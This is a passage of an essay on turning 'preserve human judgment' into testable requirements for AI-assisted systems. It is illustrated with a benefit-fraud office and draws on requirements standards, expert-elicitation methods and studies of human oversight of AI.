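In September 2025, more than 250 people from universities, industry and government attended a workshop, in Washington and online, on AI for systems engineering and systems engineering for AI (AI4SE and SE4AI). The Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), which does research for the US Department of Defense, sponsored it jointly with an Army engineering directorate. The workshop report (SERC, 2025) has a list of key points, partly written by Google's Gemini, that includes "System design must preserve human judgment." Hardly anyone would object to this requirement, but a supplier who found it in a contract from a benefit office would not know what to build.

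The supplier would have to ask whose judgment it should preserve, and about which question. The report's next sentence refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Elizabeth Mezzacappa of the Army's Armaments Center told the workshop that the challenge is to translate this language into measurable, testable requirements. She suggested measuring mission success and the operators' situation awareness, fatigue, workload and trust. These measurements can show that an operator was in a fit state to judge, but not what the operator was there to judge, which a specification has to define first.

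### Criteria for a good requirement

The International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) gives nine characteristics of a well-formed requirement in its *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), and the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 has a nearly identical list. Clauses about judgment most often fail on four of them: a requirement should be singular, unambiguous, feasible and verifiable.

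The workshop's sentence was a summary for readers and states a principle rather than a requirement, so it understandably fails all four criteria. It is not singular, because it covers every judgment anyone makes with the system, from an officer's view of a claimant's intent to a manager's choice of threshold. It is ambiguous, because a software company could read it as a call for a "confirm" button and a trade union as a ban on automated scoring. Nobody can tell whether it is feasible, because it does not specify an amount of work to compare with a budget. Nobody can verify it either, because the parties have not agreed on what would count as a failure.

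It could still be useful higher up in a specification. Engineers also want requirements to be traceable. INCOSE does not list this as a separate characteristic, but it expects each requirement to serve a need, a source or a higher-level requirement. *Writing Requirements* (2022), a set of LSU course slides on space systems, compares this to a family tree. Lower-level "children" must flow from their "parents" and support them, and engineers should question whether they need any "orphan" with no parent. Suppose a contract limits each officer to 70 claims a day. On its own, the number will look arbitrary to a manager who wants to save money. But if the limit has a parent clause that reserves the question of intent for an officer, and that clause traces to the claimant's right to individual consideration, the manager can see what a limit of 200 would give up.

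INCOSE also has rules for wording. Writers should avoid vague adjectives such as "sufficient", "adequate" and "appropriate", escape clauses such as "where possible", and the phrases "to enable" and "to allow". The last rule matters here because the requirement "The system shall allow an officer to review each flagged claim" can be met by a system with a review button that nobody presses. The weapons directive, as SERC summarizes it, also requires designers to "allow" commanders and operators to exercise control.

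Software can catch words like these. *AI-Assisted Requirements Engineering* (Levy, Winokur and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with experienced systems engineers on INCOSE's criteria. The models gave quick and consistent first assessments of wording and structure, but interpreting context and resolving ambiguity still took experts. The models were of the GPT-4 generation, and newer ones would probably do better. But some problems can't be found in the wording. The requirement "The officers shall review each of the day's 500 flagged claims by 17:00" has no vague words and anyone can test it. Whether it is feasible depends on how many officers the office employs, and neither a person nor a model can learn that from the sentence.

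### The parts of a judgment requirement

A singular requirement cannot state every condition of a judgment in one sentence. In practice, a judgment requirement consists of a parent statement that names the reserved judgment and child clauses that set its conditions. Together they must settle eight things.

The parent statement gives the question that the design reserves for human judgment. "Did this claimant conceal income deliberately?" is much narrower than "review the claim". Without a stated question, officers tend to check whatever is easiest, such as whether the payroll figures add up, and leave the system's implied answer about intent unexamined. A narrow question also carries a risk, which Tan (2026) describes for engineering reviews in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*. If reviewers look only at what the automated checks leave to them, nobody checks anything that neither covers.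 The benefit system might compare amounts while the officer considers intent, and neither would check whether the payroll entries belong to someone else with the same name. The specification should therefore also state who or what handles each neighbouring question.

When specifying who answers, it is better to name a role, the training it requires and any conflict of interest that rules someone out. For example, the engineer who set the flagging threshold should not decide whether the flags are right. A clause that asks only for "a human" lets the office give the work to whoever is free, including a temporary worker with no training in fraud cases and no standing to defend a finding before a tribunal.

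The officer also needs the original documents as evidence, and permission to look for others that nobody listed. If the specification doesn't require this, the supplier will probably show the score and a short summary, because they fit on one screen. An officer who sees only those is in the position of the prosecutor who never saw the alibi. The order in which she sees the evidence and the score matters too. Tan mentions having the person make an independent judgment before seeing the AI's advice as a possible safeguard. It will be imperfect in the benefit office, because the officer knows that the system flagged the claim even when the screen hides the score.

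If nobody specifies how long a review should take, the number of flags determines it. A minimum time on screen is easy to write but does little good, since an officer can open a claim and leave the desk. A limit on how many claims the office assigns each officer is harder to evade, and an auditor can check it against the roster.

The clause should require the review to take place after the woman's explanation arrives and before the penalty notice goes out. Without the explanation, the officer lacks the most important document in the file. If the review comes after the notice, the woman may already have missed her rent by the time an officer finds that she made a mistake.

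An officer who cannot act on her finding is only giving advice. She should be able to reject the penalty, ask for more evidence and hold the case while she waits, all without a supervisor's consent. Her power also depends on how much effort it takes to use. If agreeing with the system takes one click and disagreeing takes a two-page form, a tired officer will agree more often than she otherwise would.

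The record should hold the finding, the reasons, the name of the officer and the evidence she consulted. A tribunal cannot examine a decision without these. The office needs them too, because it cannot tell from outcomes alone how often its officers disagree with the system or with each other.

Finally, the parties need to agree on an acceptance test before delivery, or the supplier will propose one that its product passes. For the benefit system, a tester would try to send penalty notices for claims that have no finding, and would look for ways around the review screen, such as the overnight batch run, the administrator's account or a restored backup. Ordinary cases need a statistical test. If a system wrongly sent 1% of such notices, its chance of completing 299 independent trials without an error would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. An office that sees no failure in 299 trials can therefore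 conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. Tan uses the same calculation for gates that admit AI-generated work.

The software needs to be tested together with the officers who will use it. At the SERC workshop, Aditya Singh of George Washington University presented simulations of a vehicle crossing a minefield under human control, AI control and several mixtures of the two. The results for the mixtures did not fall neatly between those for human and AI control, either in speed or in the number of explosives the vehicle hit. Good results from testing the officers and the software separately would therefore be weak evidence of how they perform together. Even a joint trial shows only that the conditions for judgment exist. Checking whether officers use them requires other methods, such as planting errors for them to find.

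### Three ways to formalise it

Engineers have several models for turning these parts into a formal specification. One is IEEE 7000-2021, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers for addressing ethical concerns in system design. A project team finds out what the people affected by a system value, expresses those values as ethical requirements, derives system requirements from them and records the links. In the benefit office, claimants' dignity might lead to the requirement that a person consider the claimant's account before any fraud penalty is issued. The system would then have to block penalty notices until someone had done so. An auditor can use the records to trace the block back to the value behind it, or to check whether any clause protects a given value.

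However, a team can follow this process faithfully and still arrive at a system with no human judgment in it. A team that started from fairness might derive a maximum rate of false accusations, which a sufficiently accurate system could meet without an officer. The links explain why a clause exists, but whether it should reserve a judgment for a person depends on arguments like those in the previous section and on how well the team understood the people it consulted.

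Liu's (2026) proposal, *LERA*, starts instead from the moment when a system acts. Liu argues that most automated systems go ahead unless someone interrupts them, and that approval steps added to such systems are easy to skip or to fill in afterwards. *LERA* reverses this default. One layer judges whether the system may act, and a separate gate blocks every route to execution until it receives a valid signal from that layer. In the benefit office, the batch run, the administrator's account and the link to the payment system would all have to pass through the gate, because any route around it would let the system act regardless of the officers' findings.

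The idea is less new than Liu suggests, since banks commonly hold large payments until a second person authorises them. Liu also reports no implementation or test, but the idea is still a useful way to write the clause about the point in the process. A designer has to be careful where to apply it, though. A gate that blocks a penalty lets the claimant keep her benefit while she waits, but one that blocks the first payment on a new claim leaves her without money. Liu accepts delay in exchange for accountability when actions are irreversible, but that is justified only where waiting does less harm than a mistake.

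LERA's judgment layer may combine algorithms, rules and people, and Liu lets whoever governs the system decide who judges. LERA also does not cover the quality of the judgment, so an officer can open the gate by confirming a finding in ten seconds, without reading the file.

Tan's October 2026 framework is more specific about the person. It divides an engineering workflow into units and specifies for each one whether AI takes part and what justifies relying on the result. Some units need only a deterministic check or an established software tool. In a "Type C" unit, a result leaves the unit only through a recorded act by an identified, authorised person. AI may assist by supplying labelled advice while the person produces the decision, or it may produce a draft that the person adjudicates by accepting, revising or rejecting it.

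The benefit office could use either assistance or adjudication. With assistance, the system collects the documents and points out inconsistencies, and the officer writes the finding. With adjudication, the system drafts "The claimant knew that agency earnings counted and concealed them", and the officer decides whether to accept it. She has the same authority in both cases, but she has to work out reasons to write a finding, whereas she can accept a draft whose reasons she has barely examined. Assistance therefore looks like the better choice for a finding of deliberate concealment. For a letter explaining how the office arrived at 720 euros, adjudicating a draft saves time and risks little.

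For a Type C unit, the organisation has to establish the person's identity and authority, record the person's act, label everything that AI contributed, and record the rationale and the evidence consulted. Until it can meet all four obligations, the unit counts as not ready and people carry on without AI. Meeting them guarantees that no AI-produced result leaves the unit without an authorised person's act. Tan states that this guarantees human authority, not human correctness, and that AI advice may make the person's decisions better or worse.

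Tan applied the framework to the structural analysis of a section of an aircraft wing spar, with 17 units, ten of them Type C. The calculated stress in one part was 246.5 megapascals, just over half of the permitted 469. But the software calculated the stress by dividing the part into small elements, and the result changed by 25.9% when it used smaller ones. Tan had set a rule in advance that allowed a change of 5%, so the software did not return a pass, and the matter was left to the engineer's judgment. This is a good model for a clause on when a system must refer a case to a person, because it defines exactly when to refer the case without dictating what the person decides. The case also exposed a weakness in the rule, which did not account for the place where the stress peaked. Tan designed the framework, ran the only case and made the judgments in it, so the case shows that someone can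 apply the framework but provides little evidence about whether it improves decisions.

An office that combined all three would know why it reserves the question of intent, have a gate that no batch run can bypass, and hold a signed finding from a named officer for every penalty. But its officers might still have less than two minutes for each claim. Neither LERA nor Tan's four obligations include a minimum time, and a team that follows IEEE 7000 will have one only if it thinks to derive it.

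### The benefit office's specification

The figures in this example are illustrative. The system flags 500 claims each working day, and a proper review takes six minutes on average. The office has two officers, each with seven hours a day for reviews. Its draft requirement is "An officer shall review each flagged claim before the office imposes a penalty."

The clause is clear and names a point in the process, but the office cannot meet it properly:

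- The reviews need 500 × 6 = 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours, each day.
- The officers have 2 × 7 × 60 = 840 minutes, or 14 hours.
- At six minutes each, they can review 840 ÷ 6 = 140 claims.
- If they review all 500, each claim gets 840 ÷ 500 = 1.68 minutes, or about 1.7.

If the officers do 140 proper reviews a day, the queue grows by 360 claims daily and reaches 7,200 after 20 working days. If they instead clear all 500 claims each day, the records show 500 human reviews, but hardly anybody's explanation gets a careful reading. The second outcome is more likely to go unnoticed because the office appears to comply.

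Even these figures are probably too favourable. Suppose that nine claims in ten take six minutes, but the tenth resembles the warehouse worker's and takes 40. The average rises to 9.4 minutes, and the two officers can review only 89 claims a day. An office should time its officers on real files before it puts a number in a contract.

One remedy is to hire more officers. At seven hours per officer, fifty hours of work a day requires eight officers; with seven, the office would fall ten claims behind every day. If the average is 9.4 minutes per claim, it needs twelve. *Writing Good Requirements* (2021) notes that a technically feasible requirement may still exceed the budget, and that there is no point in writing a requirement one cannot afford. If the ministry will not pay for six more officers, the draft clause has to change.

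The office could instead cut the flags to 140 a day, but somebody would have to decide which 140. If the system passes on only its highest scores, the office may never contact a claimant who scored 0.83, and it won't contact some people who did conceal income. Choosing the largest overpayments would recover more money but concentrate suspicion on people who had worked more. Random selection would treat claimants evenly and let the office measure how good the flags are, but it would let some strong cases go. The choice isn't purely technical, so the official with authority over the scheme's goals should make it.

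The remaining option is to take no adverse action without a review. The office keeps its two officers and its 500 flags, and a flag that no officer has reviewed never leads to a penalty. Claimants still repay what they owe, since repayment does not depend on intent. The office gives up the chance to penalise some of the 360 people a day whom its officers do not reach. It also needs a rule for which flags the officers review first, and a date on which unreviewed flags lapse so that thousands of claimants do not remain under suspicion indefinitely.

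This option is feasible at any staffing level because it limits penalties rather than setting a required number of reviews. With eight officers the office reviews everyone, with two it reviews 140 a day, and with none it imposes no penalties. A staff shortage therefore leads to fewer penalties, whereas under the draft clause it meant that claimants went without a proper review. The office can add staff or reduce flags later without rewriting the clause. The clause still needs a limit on each officer's caseload, or a manager who wants more penalties can ask for faster reviews.

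The table compares weak wording with wording that someone can check. It is based on an average of six minutes per claim, which gives each officer 420 ÷ 6 = 70 claims a day. The software company is the provider and the office is the deployer.

| Part | Weak wording | Testable wording | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Officers shall exercise appropriate judgment. | For each claim under review, the officer shall record one finding: deliberate concealment, honest mistake, or insufficient evidence. | Deployer |
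| Person | A human shall be in the loop. | The office shall assign each review to an officer on its register of trained fraud assessors. | Deployer |
| Evidence | The system shall provide relevant information. | The review screen shall open with the income form, the claimant's explanation, the payroll entries and the contact log. | Provider |
| Time | Officers shall have sufficient time. | The office shall assign each officer at most 70 claims in a seven-hour day. | Deployer |
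| Point in the process | An officer shall review claims as early as practicable. | The system shall send a penalty notice only for a claim with a signed finding of deliberate concealment. | Provider |
| Powers | Officers may raise concerns about a flag. | On either of the other findings, the system shall cancel the proposed penalty within one minute, with no second approval. | Provider |
| Unreviewed flags | The office shall deal with backlogs promptly. | The system shall close a flag without a penalty if it has no signed finding 20 working days after the system raised it. | Provider |
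| Record | Officers shall document decisions as necessary. | The system shall store the officer's name, finding, written reasons and list of opened documents with the claim. | Provider |
| Acceptance test | The provider shall test human oversight. | The tester shall submit 299 randomly chosen claims without a signed finding, then repeat the attempt through the batch run, the administrator's account and a restored backup. The system shall send no penalty notice. | Both |

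The provider could pass all its tests while the office ignored the limit of 70 claims, so an auditor also needs to check that the deployer follows its own clauses. Someone senior to the manager whose budget is constrained by the figures of 70 claims and 20 days needs to be responsible for them, and only that person may change them.

### The objection that specification destroys judgment

An experienced officer might object that this table abolishes the judgment it is meant to protect, because it gives the office nine more rules. Officers would learn to produce a finding, a paragraph of reasons and a list of opened documents, and the office would treat the paperwork as the judgment. The objection is serious, because organisations do behave like this.

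However, these clauses set the conditions of a judgment and leave its content to the officer. Rules of court similarly require a judge to hear both parties before ruling, and fix who may speak and when, but leave the judge to decide whom to believe. The clauses in the table put the claimant's explanation in front of the officer and prevent the penalty from going out too early, but leave the officer to decide how much weight to give the unanswered letter.

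Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, give an example of specifying content, in rules for a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. If the person is on the floor, the robot must call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case it must not call during those four minutes. Another rule requires it to call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Formal analysis found that these rules can conflict. If the person falls and refuses help, and the alarm sounds a minute later, the robot must call within three minutes of the fall but may not call until four minutes have passed. Rules this specific let engineers find such a mistake before anyone gets hurt, and they suit a robot that may have to act when no other person is there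 to decide.

But the rule about falls has already settled a hard question. It uses assent as a stand-in for the person's autonomy and puts a refusal ahead of the risk of injury, even if the fall has left her too confused to know what she is refusing. Any weighing happened when people wrote the rule. A benefit office would also settle a hard question in advance if it wrote "The officer shall treat an unanswered letter as evidence of concealment."

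A drafter can test a clause by imagining two careful officers who read the same file and reach opposite findings. If both can comply, the clause sets a condition for the judgment. If one would have to change her finding, the clause sets the content of the judgment, and the office should either defend it openly as a rule or remove it. The requirement to give written reasons passes this test, and the requirement about the letter fails.

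The distinction is imperfect because conditions influence content. A screen that opens with four documents suggests that those four are what matters. The table includes "insufficient evidence" because an officer who could choose only "fraud" or "no fraud" would have to suppress any real doubts. Drafters can reduce this influence, but not remove it, by including a free-text field for reasons and a right to seek other evidence. Without a specification, the officer would still be influenced by the supplier's default screen and the length of the queue, which nobody would have chosen with her judgment in mind.

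Managers can also reintroduce content after the specification is finished. Suppose the office tells its officers to confirm at least 80% of flags. Every clause in the table still holds, so an auditor who reads only the specification will find nothing wrong. But an officer who has confirmed 79 of her last 100 flags now has a reason unrelated to the next claimant's file to find against that claimant. The office needs one more clause forbidding targets for the findings themselves.

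## Finding the judgments with experts

The question that the benefit office's specification reserved for an officer was easy to find because the example contained only one hard decision. A real office handles dozens of tasks, and its officers make judgments that no manual mentions and that they may no longer notice making. Engineers use the word "elicitation" for drawing out what people know, need or value so that it can become requirements.

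Asking officers to list their judgments works badly because much of what skilled people know is tacit, meaning that they use it reliably but cannot fully put it into words. In *Editorial Alignment*, a study of an online encyclopedia, Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues (2026) point out that an experienced editor may see at once that a text breaks her standards, yet be unable to state the standard beforehand. They argue that professionals asked about their standards in the abstract tend to give either official policy or personal rationalisation.

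General questions bring out what a profession values. For *The Perceived Influence of AI on the Craftsmanship of Physicians*, Lamberts, Brinkman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 Dutch hospital physicians about what craftsmanship meant in their work and how AI might affect it. The physicians spoke of giving the best possible care through judgment, empathy and an understanding of context. They thought AI could take over documentation and some analysis, but they worried about deskilling and having less room for independent judgment. Two focus groups, each with 15 physicians, hospital staff, policymakers and AI developers, then advised three invented characters, including an AI developer and a hospital policy adviser, on how to work with physicians. Seven of the project's partners helped turn the results into ten design principles, such as "let professional groups take the lead" and "safeguard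 autonomy and trust". A developer can learn from this study whom to involve and what physicians fear losing, but would need to ask about particular cases to learn which decisions about which patients to leave to a physician.

### Observation and cognitive task analysis

The simplest method is to sit beside an officer for a few days and note what she opens, in what order, where she stops and whom she asks. If one file takes her much longer than the others, it probably contains something that the rules don't settle. Observation also reveals informal tools, such as a handwritten list taped to a monitor, naming employment agencies that report wages a month late. But hard cases are rare, so an observer might wait weeks for one.

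Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding out what people notice, know and decide while they work, where older forms of task analysis mostly recorded what they did. One of its best-known methods gets around the wait by using cases that have already happened. Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Donald MacGregor published it in 1989 as the critical decision method. In a common version, the interviewer takes an expert through one difficult past case four times:

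1. The expert picks a case in which her own skill made a difference and tells the story without interruption.
2. She and the interviewer put the events on a timeline and mark each point at which she could have acted differently.
3. At each of these points, the interviewer asks what she noticed, what it meant to her, what she was trying to achieve and what else she considered.
4. The interviewer changes the facts. What would she have done if one detail had been different, and where would a new colleague have gone wrong?

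Suppose an officer picks the case of a man who failed to declare wages from a cleaning job for five months. On the first telling, she says she suspected fraud, looked at the file again and "had a feeling" that he was honest. The timeline shows that she had this feeling on the afternoon she opened his forms side by side. Asked what she saw, she remembers that the handwriting changed in June, the month the wages stopped appearing. She phoned him and learned that his wife, who had always filled in the forms, had died in May, and that a neighbour now did it for him. On the last pass, she says a new colleague would have missed the change in handwriting, because new staff read the typed summary instead of the scanned form.

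The interview showed that the officer judges whether a change in someone's pattern of declarations has an innocent explanation, and that she needs the original form to do it. Neither finding would have appeared on any list. A system that extracts the text and discards the image of the form would remove her evidence without anyone having decided to do so.

Researchers have found such cues in practice. In 1993 Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter published interviews with neonatal intensive care nurses, who could often tell that a premature baby was developing an infection before laboratory tests confirmed it. The nurses first attributed this to intuition or experience. When asked about particular babies, they described specific signs, some of which were not in the medical literature of the time.

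Klein's research also complicates the idea that judgment means weighing options. In the 1980s, he and his colleagues interviewed 26 fireground commanders and examined 156 decision points. At roughly four-fifths of these, the commander had recognised the type of situation and acted without comparing options. Asking him which options he had weighed would have invited him to make some up. The commanders were still using judgment in Kant's sense, since they had to tell what kind of case they faced. For a designer, this means asking what the expert noticed before asking how she chose. It also helps to check the expert's account against the case file, because people remember past decisions as tidier than they were.

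### An expert workshop, step by step

An interview shows what one officer does, but not whether her colleagues do the same or think they should. An expert workshop can address both questions. It is a structured meeting in which people with relevant knowledge work on set tasks and produce a recorded result.

The organisers start by choosing participants. For the benefit office, eight might be enough: three experienced officers, one new one, someone who handles appeals, an adviser who represents claimants, a former claimant and an engineer from the supplier. The new officer is there because she still notices steps that the others take without thinking. The officers' manager should probably stay out of the main session, because few people will describe how they depart from procedure in front of the person who enforces it.

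Next, the organisers prepare about ten cases, with names removed. Most should be difficult, because routine cases produce routine answers. They should include a penalty that a tribunal overturned, a flag that turned out to concern somebody else, and a pair of claims that differ in one fact, such as who employs the claimant. Each participant decides the cases alone and in writing before the meeting, because once the most senior officer has spoken, it is hard to find out what the others would have decided.

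At the meeting, the group goes through each file and writes down every point where the case could have gone differently. For each point, they ask whether a rule, a prediction or a judgment settles it. If two careful officers reached different answers and each accepts that the other's reasons were relevant, the point is probably settled by judgment. The participants then vote on which points to reserve for a person and give their reasons. The table shows an example record with invented figures.

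| Decision point | What settles it | Votes to reserve it (of 8) | Main reason against the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the payroll entries belong to this claimant? | Prediction | 3 | A father and son with the same name can share an address |
| How much did the office overpay? | Rule | 0 | None |
| Should the office phone her or write to her? | Judgment | 6 | A standard letter treats everyone alike |
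| Did she conceal income deliberately? | Judgment | 8 | None |
| When should the loss of benefit begin? | Judgment | 4 | Votes tied; a fixed date is easier to defend on appeal |

The third row is the kind of result that justifies the effort. Experienced officers consider whether a claimant is likely to open a letter, though no manual includes this step. A system that automatically sends a letter after each flag leaves them no chance to phone instead. The woman in the warehouse did not answer a letter, and the officer later has to decide what her silence means. A phone call might have made that unnecessary.

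The last column is there because a vote alone loses information. Three participants wanted a person to check whose payroll entries these are, and their reason suggests a narrower clause in which the system matches the entries and an officer checks the match when two people at one address share a name. Where a split remains, as in the last row, the organisers should report it to the official with authority over the scheme, because knowing how the work is done doesn't give participants the right to decide when people lose their income.

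Someone then drafts a requirement for each reserved point and notes which case and which remark it came from. The participants review the draft, preferably by trying it on a new case file. They may find that the drafter misunderstood them, or that a clause they agreed with in the meeting would have prevented something sensible they did recently.

Enni and colleagues followed most of these steps with a Nordic encyclopedia that was building a chatbot based on its articles. In their first workshop, in late 2025, four senior editors criticised a prototype and imagined a better one. The editors wanted reliable sources and a tone that suited younger readers, but nobody could turn this into instructions for the system. In the second workshop, in spring 2026, four editors, three from the first workshop, each received 20 real questions with the prototype's answers and edited three of the answers as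 they would edit an article. One user had asked about train departures, and the chatbot had described the history and geography of the stations before stating that an encyclopedia could not help. The editors decided that an answer should start with its conclusion.

The group collected values and rules from these edits in a list. If two entries conflicted and discussion did not resolve the conflict, the procedure was to record which took priority and when. The researchers then presented four deliberately unsuitable answers, made by telling a language model to write like a storyteller, for example, or like a social media account with emojis. From then on, the editors could make a change only if an entry on the list supported it, and if none did, they had to amend the list. The bad examples were better than discussion at revealing the editors' limits. The editors objected to chattiness, figurative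 language and any guess about what the reader knew. Several of these limits had not come up before, although both workshops had already discussed style.

The result was an "editorial standard" of five values, such as not talking down to the reader, and twelve rules, such as opening with a paragraph that summarises the answer. The developers then replaced the chatbot's conversational style with impersonal, structured text to match the standard. The editors exercised their judgment at design time because no one can review each answer before a reader sees it. Some of the rules, including the one about the opening paragraph, are easy to check, but a rule to minimise textual complexity would need a measure and a limit before a tester could use it. Management also owned the project and could override the standard without asking the editors. Enni and colleagues acknowledge that the editors had influence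 in the process but not power over it.

### Delphi rounds

When colleagues meet in a workshop, rank, friendship and a confident speaker can affect what they say. The Delphi method avoids this by keeping the experts apart. They answer a questionnaire anonymously, the organisers send everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts answer again after reading it. This continues for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing.

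Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method at the RAND Corporation in the early 1950s. In their first experiment, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to reduce American arms production by a given amount. At first, the highest estimate was about a hundred times the lowest. After five questionnaires, it was about twice the lowest, but agreement among experts does not show that they are right.

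The benefit office could use Delphi for the question about phoning. Suppose twelve officers in four towns rate, from 1 to 9, how important it is that an officer chooses how to contact each claimant. In the first round, the median is 5 and the middle half of the ratings runs from 3 to 8. The summary includes two anonymous reasons: many claimants do not open official letters, and phone calls leave no record that a tribunal can read. In the second round, the median rises to 7 and most ratings lie between 6 and 8, but two officers stay at 2. They explain that many claimants in their town need an interpreter, and the office has none available by phone. An average would not show this reason. A good drafter would add a condition to the clause that an interpreter must be available before the officer chooses.

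Because Delphi keeps officers anonymous and apart, they cannot question one another about a file or discover in conversation that they mean different things by "conceal". Delphi participants also need something to rate, so the method is better for settling how much weight to give known decision points than for discovering unknown ones. An office can combine the methods by using interviews to find the decision points, a workshop to examine them, and Delphi rounds for those on which officers seemed reluctant to contradict each other. If the aim is to expose disagreement rather than reduce it, organisers can use the policy Delphi, a variant Murray Turoff described in 1970, to collect the strongest arguments on opposing sides.

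### AutoPractices

The methods described so far start from one kind of work in one organisation. The AutoPractices Project asked more broadly what people across the whole life of a military AI system could do to preserve human agency, meaning the ability to understand a system, decide in time and affect how the system is used. Researchers at the University of Southern Denmark led the project and published the resulting toolkit in January 2026 with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

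Forty-nine people with expertise in AI, mostly in security and defence, took part in a personal capacity. They came from all regions of the world and were recruited from five groups: political and ethical, technical, legal, military, and civil society experts. Some only answered a survey or gave an interview, and others came to a workshop.

The survey ran from October 2024 to March 2025. It gave participants the project's definition of agency and a list of nine lifecycle stages, then asked eight optional, open questions. Several asked for three items, such as the most important concerns or the activities most damaging to agency. The researchers also interviewed people, adapting the questions to each person's field. They sorted the practices people named into eight themes and called the result the Map of Practices.

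Two workshops, one online in May 2025 and one in Odense in June, started from the map. Participants from different backgrounds discussed it in small groups and then together. They also worked through a scenario about a swarm of uncrewed underwater vehicles that identifies possible targets, and had to make a choice at each stage of development. Before development, for example, they had to choose between a swarm that selects which data its operators see and one that sends them all the data, but with delays.

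One of the later choices is especially useful for finding judgments. Suppose a vehicle asks an operator about an object it cannot identify, and she sees that the object is harmless. In one version of the design, she can immediately update the whole swarm so that no vehicle asks about such objects again. In the other, she can only log this one object as harmless, and any change to the swarm's logic must be tested first. Someone who asked only whether "a human decides" would miss that in the first version, her judgment about one object becomes an untested rule for all later cases.

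The researchers drafted the toolkit from all of this material, sent it to the 21 people, out of the 49, who had attended a workshop, and revised it in response to the comments. Of the 54 practices in the finished toolkit, 49 belong to particular stages of a lifecycle model borrowed from an engineering standards body, which runs from the decisions before development to a system's retirement. The other five apply throughout. Each practice is marked with the elements of agency it supports. For example, setting clear objectives before development helps people understand the system, while designing mechanisms for human intervention helps them decide and act.

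Some participants said the project's definition of agency seemed to be about the moment of use, but most of their own answers concerned earlier stages. One warned that if nobody exercises agency early on, by the time of use "it might be too late". For example, an operator who receives only the data the swarm selects cannot ask for the rest if the designers never built a way to send it.

The toolkit is more useful for showing where in a system's life to look for judgments than for identifying what they are. It assumes that human agency should be strengthened. Survey respondents were asked how to do this, so their answers are not evidence that it should be done. Many of the practices are also still principles. "Use appropriate datasets" contains "appropriate", an adjective that INCOSE tells engineers to avoid. A more promising practice is to test whether the intended users have all the information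 they need to make lawful decisions and exercise ethical judgment. To turn this into a clause, a navy would have to name the user, the decision and the information. For example, the clause could require that the operator have the original sonar image when deciding whether an object is a threat.

The toolkit leaves that work to the organisations that adopt it and recommends that they develop their own ways to apply the practices. It predicts that change will be gradual and depend on how much room existing policies leave, and that some practices will need adapting as AI agents become more common.

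### Overseeing an automated grader

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) studied what experts need from an interface when they have to oversee an AI system doing a task they used to do themselves. They gave participants the work first and asked them about it afterwards. The task was grading student tests. The researchers recruited twelve people, aged 20 to 32, by contacting psychology researchers and former tutors of a programming course. All twelve had graded tests before, but hardly any had used AI to do it. They worked in four groups of three, with two groups from computer science and two from psychology, and each group met for two two-hour sessions.

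In the first session, each participant received a printed model solution and a stack of graded answers, 41 for a psychology exercise and 41 for a programming exercise. The psychology answers came from real, anonymised exams. OpenAI's o4-mini, a language model, wrote the programming answers and graded both sets. Participants had 20 minutes to check the grades, less than 15 seconds per answer. The researchers told them the aim was to try out strategies, not to finish.

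In one example, a question asked for which starting numbers a short program would stop. The program subtracts 2 from the number until it reaches exactly 5, so it stops only for odd numbers from 5 upwards. The answer given was that it stops for every number from 5 upwards and never for smaller ones, which is right about the smaller numbers but wrong about even numbers above 5. The model solution allotted one point for stating when the program stops and one for stating when it does not. The AI gave zero points. A strict grader might agree because both statements are incomplete, while a generous one might give some credit, and the marking scheme does not settle which grade is right.

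Afterwards, participants wrote their strategies and problems on sticky notes and grouped them. In the second session they sketched eight ideas in eight minutes, and then each group built a paper model of the interface it would have liked. Three researchers analysed the video recordings for recurring themes.

Most participants had begun by regrading every test and comparing their grade with the AI's. They found this slow and pointless, and one said "because of the formatting of the answers, I reverted to old habits". On reflection, they proposed checking only some of the tests, but differed on which. Some would look for points the AI had awarded wrongly, especially in answers with full marks, no marks or unusual content. One participant had taken points away from students in this way and felt bad about it. Another had looked for students whom an AI error would cause to fail, and had a more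 positive experience than the rest of the group.

Faas and colleagues identified four needs from the discussions: to understand one's role, to understand the AI, to contribute something meaningful, and to have contact with other people and with the AI as a kind of colleague. The paper interfaces reflected these needs. All four groups added ways to sort or group the tests so that overseers could focus on the important ones. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each grade because it encouraged people to regrade everything, and one of these groups also separated finding errors from correcting them.

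The researchers then compared the findings with SMART, a model from organisational psychology that describes good work as stimulating, offering mastery and autonomy, connecting people with others, and making tolerable demands. The comparison produced twelve considerations for designers. One concerns how the parts of an interface affect people's view of their role, and another how an overseer can see the effects of stepping in. Unlike a list of complaints, the model links features of a screen to boredom, overload and motivation, which affect whether people go on paying attention. The considerations are points for designers to think about, and the work has not yet shown that an interface built on them helps people catch more errors. Faas and colleagues call for longer studies with people who oversee AI regularly.

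The participants' frustration should be interpreted with some caution, because the researchers had told them before they began that such work can be "very tiring, frustrating, and hard" and that people have not been able to improve on the accuracy of AI systems. Some would probably have been frustrated anyway. The drift into regrading is stronger evidence, because participants regraded the tests even though the researchers had told them they were there to oversee the AI.

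The participants had instructions to check the grading for errors, but nobody had told them which judgment was theirs. They asked at least three different questions: whether each grade is right, whether the AI has given away points, and whether a student is about to fail unfairly. A designer could reserve any of these judgments for a person, and each requires different evidence and a different amount of work. For example, if 41 students took a test and four fell just below the pass mark, someone checking only for unfair fails could spend five minutes on each of the four in the same 20 minutes.

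The missing accept button shows the risk of copying a result from one design to another. Leaving out the button makes sense for overseers who watch how a grading system performs as a whole. But in the benefit office, removing the step in which the officer records a finding would remove the judgment the design is meant to protect.

### Scoring forms

Workshops are slow, and an organisation with 300 tasks cannot hold one for each. Many organisations use a scoring form instead. Somebody rates each task on a few criteria, adds up the points, and automates the tasks that score above a threshold. Some forms begin with gates, yes-or-no conditions a task must meet before anyone adds up its points.

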